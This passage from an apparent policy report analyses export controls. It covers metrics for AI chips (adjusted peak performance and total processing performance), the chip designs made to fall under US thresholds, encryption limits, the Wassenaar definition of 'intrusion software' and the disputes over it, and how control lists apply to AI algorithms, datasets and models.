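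The new measure dealt with clusters by ignoring most of them. If standard networking equipment such as Ethernet connects the machines, the exporter scores only the fastest one. If the manufacturer has built a special high-speed network, the exporter adds up all the processors. The guide gives two examples that use processors with the same speed of 0.0052 teraflops:

- In an Ethernet cluster of four-processor servers, one server scores 4 × 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00624. The whole cluster also scores 0.00624, however many servers it has.
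- A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors and a special network scores 4,096 × 0.3 × 0.0052 = 6.39.

A cluster of 1,024 of those servers would also contain 4,096 processors, but its score would be about a thousandth of the Cray's. Under the 2006 limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, the Cray needed a licence and the cluster didn't. Regulators had stopped trying to control what anyone could assemble from common parts, and concentrated on expensive machines that manufacturers built to order. By 2023, the Wassenaar limit on this measure had risen to 70 weighted teraflops.

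### One AI chip under two measures

Simulations of airflow or explosions often need 64-bit arithmetic, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models need much less precision, so developers usually train and run them with 16 bits per number or fewer, which lets a chip do many more operations per second. Adjusted peak performance does not count any of these lower-precision operations.

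In October 2022 the United States introduced its own controls on AI chips, outside the Wassenaar lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified them by the role of such chips in developing weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The rules use a measure that has been called total processing performance, or TPP, since 2023:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

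The exporter calculates this for each bit length that the chip supports and takes the highest result. The rate is the theoretical peak for the multiply-and-add steps that make up most of an AI model's computation, and each step counts as two operations.

The H200, a chip for AI data centres from the American company Nvidia, shows how far the measures diverge. It performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, as Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates. Nvidia lists its peak 64-bit rate as 67 teraflops. The two scores are:

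| Measure | Calculation for one H200 | Score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted peak performance | 67 × 0.3 | 20.1 | 70 | Below the limit |
| Total processing performance | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 4,800 | More than three times the limit |

Even with the higher weight of 0.9, the chip's adjusted peak performance would be only 60.3. This older measure leaves out nearly all the arithmetic that AI companies buy the chip to do.

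An exporter normally calculates adjusted peak performance for a complete computer, and a server with eight H200s would score about 161 weighted teraflops, well over the limit. But a manufacturer can avoid that result by cutting a chip's 64-bit speed, which AI customers hardly use. Nvidia did roughly this with the H800, a chip it made for China. The H800 has the same 16-bit speed as the H200, but its 64-bit speed is only about 1 teraflop. Eight H800s would score 2.4 weighted teraflops, although each has the same TPP as an H200.

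MTOPS had faults, but it would have counted 16-bit operations at half weight. The 2006 change made the score simpler and better suited to the supercomputers of the time, but worse at identifying the machines that later mattered for AI.

### Chips designed around the limits

The October 2022 entry covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure later called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip from 2020, only just met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

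Because both conditions had to hold, Nvidia needed to change only one. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had a 400-gigabyte connection. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of its much faster H100 with the same limit on its connection. The slower connection hindered customers training a large model across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. It made little difference to work that fitted on one chip.

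The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in October 2023 by dropping the connection speed. It kept the processing score and added performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only parts made with modern, non-flat transistors count towards the area.) Without this second parameter, a company could have divided one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and left the buyer to combine them. The rule has two bands:

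| Band | A chip falls in it if |
|---|---|
| Upper | its TPP is at least 4,800; or its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92 |
| Lower | its TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and its density at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or its TPP is at least 1,600, and its density at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. Like the exemption for passenger-car cameras, this makes an otherwise numerical entry depend partly on purpose. The thresholds of 4,800 for TPP and 5.92 for density are both just below the A100's values.

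Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. It therefore fell outside both bands. The H200's TPP is more than six times as high.

But the H20 was better than its score suggested, because it could read from memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The regulators had measured the property that limits training, but many customers also wanted chips to run models.

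In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip, or any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, to China. The government did this without changing the published thresholds. A few months later it began to grant licences, and the thresholds were still the same.

### The rules for H200-class chips

The government went further on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. Officials now review applications to export such chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule left the 2023 thresholds in place. An H200 still needs a licence because its TPP is far above 4,800, but the exporter now has a chance of getting one.

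The new limits also match particular products. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Introl lists the MI325X at a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so it only just qualifies. The rule does not link the TPP limit of 21,000 to any weapon or military task.

Most of the other conditions concern quantities, supply and customers:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
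- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm its specifications.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited users do not get access to the chips over the internet.

The volume cap reduces the incentive to design chips around a threshold. It limits a chip's sales to China to half of its American sales, so a chip made only for China could not be sold there at all. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* concludes that the rule effectively excludes special Chinese versions. The cap also addresses the total computing power a country accumulates, which a limit on individual chips cannot do.

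The easier treatment covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still refuse applications by default if a company wants to re-export the chips from a third country or if the customer is a foreign branch of a Chinese firm.

### The case for a rough limit

Hardware controls can be defended even if their threshold does not match a military function. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that a country gains when its adversaries have to obtain technology at "greater cost, effort, delay, and uncertainty". By that standard, a limit can be useful even if everyone can eventually get around it. For example, a team might have to build its own cluster, rewrite its programs and wait two weeks for a result that its rivals get overnight. Goodman and colleagues warned in the same study, however, that this disadvantage shrinks rapidly once computers of the necessary speed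 are on sale everywhere.

AI chips are easier to control in that respect than the personal computers of 2000. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing hardware is a better point of control than data, algorithms or finished models. Large data centres are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can duplicate it. Officials can count chips and add up their computing power. Only a few companies design the chips or make the equipment to manufacture them. Limits on the computing used to train a model rest on similar reasoning.

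These advantages help a government enforce a limit but not decide where to set it. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the chip controls have no mechanism to stop a buyer from combining weaker chips into clusters, renting equivalent power from a cloud company or obtaining chips through a third country. Preventing these practices requires other measures, such as inspections, customer checks or devices built into the chips.

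Sastry and colleagues also recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, to protect privacy and ordinary business. They accept that this leaves a gap, because specialised military AI may need little computing power and still pose a major risk.

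## What happened when lists defined software by what it does?

Engineers can calculate the speed of a computer or chip without knowing what the customer will run on it. Most software has no comparable number, so the people who write control lists have to describe what it does. The Wassenaar members did this for encryption, where they could add a number to the description, and in 2013 for spyware, where they had no number.

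### Encryption and the length of a key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, which is a secret number, can read it. Part 2 of Category 5 covers products designed or modified to keep data confidential in this way, if the encryption exceeds a threshold. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble the data, while asymmetric encryption uses two different but mathematically related keys. The UK government's list of December 2025 has these thresholds:

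| Type of encryption | Covered if |
|---|---|
| Symmetric | the key is longer than 56 bits |
| Asymmetric, based on the difficulty of factoring a large number (such as RSA) | the number is longer than 512 bits |
| Asymmetric, based on discrete logarithms in a finite field (such as Diffie-Hellman) | the field size is greater than 512 bits |
| Asymmetric, based on discrete logarithms in other groups, such as elliptic curves | the size is greater than 112 bits |
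| Asymmetric, designed to resist quantum computers | it uses one of three families of mathematical problem, at any key length |

According to *Key Length*, a guidance page from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), products at or below these thresholds fall outside the main entry, but another entry may still cover them.

Control lists could use key length to define encryption software because it is closely related to what governments care about, which is whether an outsider can read the message. If a symmetric method has no weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 56-bit key has 2<sup>56</sup>, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. A machine that tests a trillion keys per second would try them all in 20 hours. With a 128-bit key, the same machine would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years. Designers also choose the key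 length in advance and state it in the specifications, so an exporter can classify a product without testing it.

Asymmetric methods need separate thresholds because attackers have faster ways to break them than trying every key. The drafters set no threshold for the quantum-resistant methods. They named the mathematical problems these methods rely on and gave examples such as Kyber and McEliece, so the entry covers both weak and strong versions.

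Whether the entry applies also depends on what the encryption is for. It leaves out encryption that only checks a user's identity, signs a document, protects films from copying or secures a bank payment. A company could use the same 256-bit method in two products, one that hides messages and one that handles bank payments, and the entry would cover only the first.

Ordinary phones and web browsers now use keys of 128 bits or more, so a 56-bit threshold on its own would cover almost everything. Governments dealt with a similar problem in computers by repeatedly raising the limit, but for encryption they relied on exemptions. As a result, for most products, the way a company sells the encryption matters more than its strength. The general retail exemption doesn't apply to encryption, but Category 5 has its own version, the Cryptography Note. It keeps the conditions on retail sale and easy installation,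 and adds that users must not be able to change the encryption easily. The product must also interest a wide range of people and businesses, and its price must be available without consulting the seller. Officials may consider typical customers and the technical skill a product requires.

At first this exemption covered only products with symmetric keys of up to 64 bits. Following a change to the Wassenaar list, a US rule by BIS (2002) extended it to products with longer keys. According to BIS (2002) in its answers to exporters' questions, American companies could export these products after a 30-day government review, without a licence or later reports. Officials had largely stopped trying to keep strong encryption away from ordinary buyers. They could not have blocked access completely, because the public-domain exemption lets a programmer publish encryption software for anyone to download.

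The control still applies to specialised products that shops don't sell and to equipment for breaking encryption. It also covers some products by accident. Phone companies use "lawful interception" systems to hand over customers' communications to the police. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bromley and Maletta (2025) note that some of these systems need a licence because of the encryption they contain. The reason a government might worry about these systems is unrelated to their key length.

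### The definition of "intrusion software"

After the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, journalists reported that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments accused of serious human rights abuses. One product the drafters had in mind was FinFisher, according to Just Security. Its maker marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware covertly through security lapses in software updates. In 2013 the Wassenaar members added entries for tools of this kind, based on a new term, "intrusion software". The definition has three elements:

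| Element | What it describes | Legitimate software that shares it |
|---|---|---|
| "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat protective countermeasures | Purpose of the design | Programs that test whether a company's antivirus protection works |
| Extracts data, or modifies system or user data | Function | Backup programs |
| Performs "modification of the standard execution path of a program or process" so that it runs instructions from outside | Function | Security patches |

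Software must have the first element and at least one of the other two. None of the three elements contains a number. The definition excludes some common products by name, including debuggers, which programmers use to find errors, and software that owners install to track lost devices.

The entries control the systems and software that generate intrusion software, deliver it or give it commands, but not intrusion software itself. If police put spyware on a journalist's phone, the spyware is intrusion software, and the program on the police server that installs it and sends it commands is the item that needs a licence. Another entry covers technology for developing intrusion software, and it caused much of the trouble that followed.

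### The objections from security researchers

People who protect computers often do the same things as people who attack them. They write exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove the flaw is real. They also run penetration tests, attacking a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Symantec, FireEye and other security companies said the definition covered products that "hook" into a system and modify its code to protect it. The technology entry would have covered demonstration exploits and tools that search for flaws automatically.

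The computer scientist Sergey Bratus raised a more fundamental objection in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015). He argues that the drafters wanted to describe a technical capability without judging anyone's intentions, but that the word "standard" defeated this aim. Nobody can tell from a program's code which of its possible paths is the standard one. It can't be defined as the path the program follows most often, because programs must also handle rare cases correctly. Only the programmers' intentions can determine which path is standard, and programmers have sometimes disowned a little-used feature only after attackers exploited it, in some cases more than 20 years later. Patches also change execution paths, as do the linkers that join pieces of code together.

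However, a patch that changes a program's execution path meets the definition only if it is also designed to avoid detection or defeat a protection. Bratus replies that this condition hardly narrows the definition. An exploit that cannot get past current protections is obsolete, so defenders have little reason to study it. Criminals also protect their own software, and anyone who cleans an infected computer has to defeat those protections. This reply is persuasive for exploits and penetration-testing tools, which have to imitate a real attacker, but weaker for ordinary patches and linkers, which seldom need to evade anything.

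Supporters of the controls thought critics had misread them. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* stresses that the controls apply to the software used to create, deliver and instruct malware, not to the malware that infects a device. Access Now, a digital-rights group, called the controls "poorly understood", partly because the definition and the entries are in separate places. That defence works for the two entries on systems and software, but it does not answer the complaint about the technology entry, which applies directly to knowledge of how to build intrusion software.

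The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups were among the supporters who accepted that the text was too broad and wanted to fix it. Their joint comments to the US government described evidence that repressive governments had used exported surveillance tools to abuse human rights, and recommended ways to tailor the American rule (EFF, 2015).

### Repairing the text

BIS had proposed that rule on 20 May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, by its later account in the Federal Register (2021). Many commenters said the entries didn't accurately describe the intended items and would burden legitimate business with licence applications, and that the technology entry could cripple research. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal, and the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text.

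All 41 members at the time had to agree. In December 2016 they accepted some minor changes of wording but not the American requests, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*. A year later they agreed on three larger changes:

- They put the phrase "command and control" into the hardware and software entries, to single out tools that people can use maliciously.
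- They exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
- They exempted software limited to providing updates, if the update works only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator.

The security writer Martijn Grooten had thought it reasonable for Wassenaar to cover digital weapons. The title of his article on the revision, *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (Grooten, 2017), sums up what the industry had gained. (A botnet is a network of hijacked computers.)

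These exemptions add conditions about people without refining the description of the software. "Vulnerability disclosure" means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, for the purpose of fixing it. The update exemption depends on the owner's consent. Nobody can establish a recipient's job or an owner's consent by examining the code.

The members also left some of the hardest cases unresolved. Bromley and Maletta point out that the 2017 notes did not explicitly exclude penetration-testing tools or exploits, and that some governments appear to use the entries to control advanced versions of both.

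### The American licence exception

BIS published a new rule in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. More than eight years had passed since the Wassenaar decision. The rule adopted the revised entries and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. An exporter can use the exception to send these items to most countries without a licence, but not if:

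- the destination is one of a few countries under the strictest US controls;
- the customer is a government body in a larger group of countries of concern, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan;
- the customer is a private party in certain of those countries, unless it is a US subsidiary, a financial or insurance company or a civilian medical institution, or the export is for disclosing a flaw or responding to an incident;
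- the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system without its owner's authorisation.

BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new intrusion entries would qualify for the exception and that only 50 would need a licence application. It had no trade data on these products and derived both figures from general statistics. It put the annual paperwork cost of the whole rule at $2,520, but this covered only the time spent filling in applications, not the time spent deciding whether one was necessary. The law firm DLA Piper expected that decision to be difficult. Its *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow subset of exports. In guidance for exporters, BIS (2022) was still addressing whether the rule covered tools for "jailbreaking" phones, which remove the maker's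 restrictions, and how it affected multinational companies that monitor their own foreign networks.

A hypothetical case shows how much the result depends on facts outside the software. An American researcher writes a document explaining how to build a working exploit for a popular phone. Under the US rules, and assuming that no other entry applies, the document's status depends on what the researcher does with it:

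| What the researcher does | Licence needed? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it to the phone's maker so that the maker can fix the flaw | No | Recipient and purpose |
| Publishes it for anyone to read | No | Availability |
| Sells it to a security company in France | No | Destination and type of customer |
| Sells it to the same company, with reason to know that the company will break into phones without permission | Yes | Expected use |
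| Sells it to an intelligence agency in a country of concern | Yes | Destination and type of customer |

### What a function cannot settle

When harmful and protective tools share a function, drafters need another way to tell them apart. The original definition used design purpose, but a good penetration-testing tool and a criminal's tool may both be designed to get past antivirus software. Destination is easier to check, though a hospital and a secret police force can be in the same country. The type of customer separates those two, but a customer can pass the software on. Authorisation from the target system's owner comes closest to distinguishing a test from a break-in, but it can change each time someone uses the program, so an exporter has to predict it. AI models that can find flaws in code raise the same difficulty, because their users may fix the flaws or exploit them.

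Drafters can avoid some of this by requiring several functions that few ordinary products combine. In 2013 the Wassenaar members also added an entry for systems that monitor internet traffic. It covers only systems that extract and index the content of that traffic, search it using personal details such as names or phone numbers, and map the relationships between people. A company that just wants to keep its network running has little use for the whole combination. The entry was also in the American proposal of 2015, where it drew far fewer comments than the intrusion entries. US officials later used a similar combination of functions to describe software that analyses imagery with neural networks.

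A narrower description also leaves more out. Since 2019 the list has covered forensic tools that get around a phone's access controls and extract "raw data", meaning data the phone's operating system has not interpreted. A tool that only copies files through the operating system is not covered, although police could use either kind to read a dissident's messages. Bromley and Maletta cite reports of companies supplying forensic tools that needed no licence because they did not meet the technical description.

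Even so, licence applications for surveillance exports give governments a record of who sells these tools and to whom, and a chance to refuse a sale. The industry is also small. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 companies that make spyware, and all but two are in states that apply the Wassenaar list or the EU list based on it. The two exceptions are in China, though the survey probably missed some companies there and in Russia. The results therefore depend less on whether a government has a list than on how it reads the entries and whether it is willing to refuse a licence. Bromley and Brockmann (2026) report in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* that governments differ on both.

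The EU addresses the gaps with an end-use control. Its 2021 regulation can require a licence for unlisted items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" if the buyer may intend them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters and officials must judge why someone made the product and what the buyer will do with it.

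## Which AI systems do the lists already cover, and in what words?

Many AI systems already need an export licence because a control list describes what they do, or the equipment they belong to, without calling them AI. Software that guides a torpedo needs a licence whether programmers wrote its rules by hand or trained it on recordings of ships' engines. The table shows the main entries that can cover AI. The dual-use wording comes from Wassenaar's 2022 edition, and the military wording from the UK government's list of December 2025.

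| Item | Wording | What identifies the item |
|---|---|---|
| Computers (dual-use) | "neural computers" | Technique |
| Chips (dual-use) | "neural network integrated circuits" | Technique |
| Unmanned submersibles (dual-use) | "deciding a course relative to any geographical reference without real-time human assistance" | Function |
| Drones (dual-use) | Flight time of at least 60 minutes, or at least 30 with stable flight in strong gusts | Numbers |
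| Targeting equipment (military, ML5) | "Target acquisition, designation, range-finding, surveillance or tracking systems"; "Detection, recognition or identification equipment" | Function and design intent |
| Unmanned aircraft (military, ML10) | "autonomous programmable vehicles" | Type of vehicle and design intent |
| Reference data (military, ML17) | "Libraries" for use with listed military equipment | Design intent |
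| Software (military, ML21) | "specially designed or modified" for listed equipment or for military use | Design intent |
| Technology (military, ML22) | "required" to develop, produce or operate a listed item | Link to a listed item |

### Neural computers, submersibles and drones

A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. A technical note limits the term "neural computers" to machines whose hardware can change the strength and number of the connections between its parts in response to earlier data. The industry now simulates neural networks in software, on chips that do ordinary arithmetic very quickly, so an Nvidia H200 does not fit the definition. The entry for neural-network circuits has no such definition and no threshold, so on a literal reading it could cover the part of a phone's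 processor that recognises faces in photographs. The American chip controls of 2022 used numerical thresholds to identify the important hardware.

The wording for submersibles has aged better because it describes what the vehicle does. It applies equally to a craft that follows programmed waypoints and to one that a trained model steers, even if the second is much more capable.

The dual-use entry for drones covers craft designed to fly beyond the operator's natural sight. Their status then depends on how long they can stay in the air, so a drone that a pilot steers by video link has the same status as one that steers itself if both can fly for the same time. In January 2026, a rule published in the Federal Register eased US controls on the drones with shorter flight times. Before that, exporters could send them without a licence only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

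### Military equipment and its software

Most of the British military entries in the table apply only to items specially designed or modified for military use, so the drafters don't have to describe the AI. ML5 covers a recognition system in a tank's gunsight whether it compares shapes with stored templates or uses a neural network, and it sets no minimum accuracy. It does not cover a similar system that sorts parcels in a warehouse.

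The software entry, ML21, covers software for developing, producing, operating or maintaining listed equipment, which would include the model in the gunsight. It also covers software for simulating military scenarios, for command and intelligence systems, and for "military offensive cyber operations". An AI model that finds flaws in any program it is given would not meet this last description merely because an army could use it.

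ML21.c comes closest to a definition by function. It covers software specially designed or modified to let unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. For example, a program that makes a small consumer camera drone follow a vehicle and dive into it would need an export licence. For an ordinary computer with such software installed, a note refers exporters to the entry for the military equipment the computer imitates.

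Training data may fall under ML17, where the UK government defines a "library" as a collection of technical information that may improve the performance of equipment that refers to it. A database of radar signatures is an obvious case. A set of labelled thermal images of tanks might also qualify if someone assembled it for a listed targeting system, although a network refers to the images only during training.

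The American munitions list has more specific wording on autonomy. eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* includes firearms "specially designed to integrate fire control, automatic tracking, or automatic firing". Another entry covers "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control systems", which change an aircraft's path without waiting for the pilot, to reduce the danger from an enemy. The State Department clarified that phrase in *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016).

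The aircraft category has also included drone control systems "with swarming capability", which the text describes as drones interacting to avoid collisions and stay together or, if they are armed, to coordinate their targeting. The first half of that description has no military condition, so read literally it would cover crop-spraying drones that exchange their positions to keep their spacing. A control based only on function can therefore cover too much, even on a munitions list.

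American officials have also warned exporters against relying on everyday names. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2025), exporters must judge unmanned ground vehicles by the criteria for ground vehicles, even if people call them "robots". Those criteria apply regardless of how a vehicle moves and who or what controls it.

### The 2018 consultation on AI techniques

The United States considered a different approach in 2018. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act that August, which told the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. In November the department asked the public how to identify them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) set out 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The second was "artificial intelligence (AI) and machine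 learning technology", with eleven examples:

- neural networks and deep learning;
- evolutionary and genetic computation;
- reinforcement learning;
- computer vision;
- expert systems;
- speech and audio processing;
- natural language processing;
- planning, including scheduling and game playing;
- audio and video manipulation, such as voice cloning and deepfakes;
- AI cloud technologies;
- AI chipsets.

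These labels name different kinds of things. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a model, computer vision is a task, and a deepfake is a product. A single system, such as a neural network that recognises speech, can fit several labels. None of the labels has a threshold or a military condition, so "natural language processing" covers both a spelling checker and a system that sifts intercepted messages. Readers also can't interpret "AI chipsets" unless they already know what AI is.

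The department called the categories "representative" and asked whether they contained specific technologies that deserved control, rather than proposing to control everything in them. It also asked how to define an emerging technology, how far other countries had developed these technologies, and how controls would affect American leadership. The Act required officials to consider whether controls would slow the spread of a technology abroad. The department said it did not want to extend its powers to fundamental research.

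The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, asked the department to leave AI out altogether. It pointed out that many of the techniques were old: companies had used expert systems since at least the 1980s, and natural language processing dated from the 1950s. It also expected most uses of AI to be civilian, and foreign firms to take over any sales that American companies lost. But an old field can still contain something new. Language models, which came out of natural language processing, later became the best-known AI systems. The objection about age is therefore stronger against the labels than against a narrower entry within one of them.

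Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) that software is easy to copy or steal and hard to define precisely in law. He thought it impractical to list all the principles, algorithms, model designs, weights and datasets involved in AI development. He also argued that a vague rule would lead careful researchers to share less than the law allowed, while "the brazen will exploit the ambiguity to avoid compliance".

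Matheny still accepted controls on a few products prone to misuse by authoritarian states. These included AI products designed for police and intelligence agencies and, when sold to certain customers, components of automated censorship tools and biometric systems for mass surveillance. A list can describe such products by their task and likely buyer, without defining what counts as AI.

### The control on geospatial imagery software

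In January 2020 the United States controlled one narrow kind of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software specially designed to train a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network" to analyse geospatial imagery and "point clouds". A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Geospatial imagery shows places on the Earth and records where they are, as in satellite photographs. A point cloud is a set of points with coordinates, such as a laser scan of a landscape.

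The software had to meet four conditions, which are easier to follow with an analyst who wants to find a certain type of aircraft:

1. The analyst can mark examples of the aircraft, and of other objects, through a graphical interface.
2. The software adjusts the scale, colour and rotation of the aircraft examples to reduce the differences between them.
3. It trains the network on both sets of examples.
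4. It uses the trained network to find the aircraft in other images, by matching the pattern of its rotation.

Rotation matters because an aircraft photographed from above can point in any direction. The entry specified a design purpose, a technique and several functions but contained no numbers, so it applied to aircraft-detection software regardless of accuracy.

The entry left out a great deal because software had to meet all four conditions. A program with the same abilities but no graphical interface would not have met the first condition. Neither would a file of trained weights on its own, although those weights might be what a foreign air force wanted. The entry also specified a convolutional network. Later in 2020, Google researchers published the vision transformer, which can analyse images without convolution. Otherwise identical software built around it would have been outside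 the entry.

The text also left its scope unclear, because its only technical note defined "point cloud" but not "geospatial imagery" or the kind of network. In *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, the optics society SPIE thought officials probably had military intelligence in mind, but advised companies with similar technology, such as software for autonomous vehicles, to check whether the control affected them.

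Exports to every country except Canada needed a licence, unless they were made to or by the US government. Officials had imposed the control through an emergency procedure, dating from 2012, for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage but are not yet on the main list. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) stressed that the control did not come out of the review of emerging technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) later blurred this distinction by calling the software an emerging technology and linking the control to the 2018 Act.

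Under the procedure, a control lasts one year. Officials may extend it twice, for a year each time, if they have proposed the control to the relevant international group. The United States proposed this one to Wassenaar during the first year, but the pandemic kept the members from meeting formally in 2020. Their limited talks in 2021 left too little time to discuss it. The second extension moved the end date to 6 January 2023. Any further extension would have needed a special finding by a senior Commerce official, published in the Federal Register.

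In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still included the entry, with the same end date and no amendment after January 2022. By its own terms, the control has lapsed. The software would now fall under EAR99, the class for items that American export law covers but the control list does not specify. Such items generally need a licence only for embargoed countries or for prohibited users and uses. A later American entry, for the weights of large AI models, defined the models by the compute used to train them instead of by their function.

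### Classifying an algorithm, a dataset and a model

If an AI system has no list entry of its own, its exporter has to work out whether it belongs to an item that does. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI (2026) sets out a way to do this by looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development, from choosing a goal and preparing data to selecting a learning method and training the model. The further development has gone, the easier it usually is to tell what the system is intended for.

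Basic learning algorithms seldom qualify as "required" technology, because developers use the same ones for almost everything. Raw data also gives little indication of a model's purpose. The purpose becomes clearer once people select, label and augment the data for a task, and clearer still in the trained model. Brockmann adds that many arms producers prepare their own data or commission a private dataset, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

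The exporter must also decide whether a model is software or technology, since different tests apply. Software for a listed item must be specially designed or modified for it, while technology must be required for it. The UK's military list defines software as programmes, meaning sequences of instructions that a computer can execute. A weights file mostly contains numbers that a separate program uses, so it fits better under the definition of technology, which covers information in forms such as "models" or "algorithms". The weights and the program that runs them may together count as software. Brockmann treats both classifications as possible.

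A hypothetical case illustrates the method. A company takes a general vision model, trained on ten million everyday photographs, that can tell a bus from a lorry. It collects 50,000 thermal images of armoured vehicles and labels each with the type of vehicle and the viewing angle. It then trains the model further so that a sight for an anti-tank weapon can tell one army's tanks from another's. Assuming that the sight is on the British military list and that the company has published nothing, the likely results are:

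| Item | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Not controlled | It can train models for almost any task |
| General vision model | Not controlled | Its developer made it for many uses |
| Unlabelled thermal images | Probably not controlled | They are not yet prepared for the sight |
| Labelled thermal images | Possibly controlled | They may be "required" to develop the sight, or count as a "library" |
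| Finished armoured-vehicle model | Controlled | The company made it to operate the sight |

The general model stays uncontrolled, even though the finished model could not exist without it, because only the further training is peculiarly responsible for the controlled function. Developers can sometimes store the results of further training in a small separate file that changes the general model's behaviour when loaded with it. On this reading, the company would need a licence to export the small file but not the general model.

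Suppose a newspaper trains the same general model on the same labelled images to count tanks in war photographs. Its model could have the same abilities as the company's. Officials who take "specially designed" to refer to purpose would probably not control the newspaper's model. Officials who look at its features might, because it has what the sight needs to recognise a tank. Brockmann notes that states differ in how strictly they apply these terms.

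The method works least well for general models that can already do the military task. Some models can identify a vehicle in a photograph from a written request, with no further training. Nobody designed them for a gunsight, so they show few of the signs of purpose that the method relies on. Brockmann accepts that off-the-shelf models may be used in sensitive military systems, but argues that export controls cannot cover every transfer without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. End-use controls can still apply to such transfers.

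### Proposals for guidance and new entries

Brockmann recommends that governments explain how they interpret "required" and "specially designed or modified" for algorithms, data and models. Published guidance could help the newspaper work out whether the controls apply to it, and would also show where countries disagree. Governments could also say which uses of AI should trigger controls, which might include fully autonomous weapons. No treaty or agreed standard currently specifies which military uses of AI call for especially strict treatment. Until governments decide which uses to control, the drafters of a list entry do not know what it is meant to prevent.

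Another proposal is to add entries for particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition systems, to the Wassenaar or EU lists, with parameters in their software and technology controls. Brockmann does not suggest which parameters or values to use. If an entry set a performance level for facial recognition, the "required" data would be the data responsible for reaching that level. An exporter could then classify a dataset by comparing the system's results with and without it, which is easier than arguing about why someone collected the data.

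The last proposal would extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and customers. It could cover the general vision model that the other proposals leave uncontrolled, at least when the seller has some idea who is buying it.

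## How well does training compute pick out the AI models of concern?

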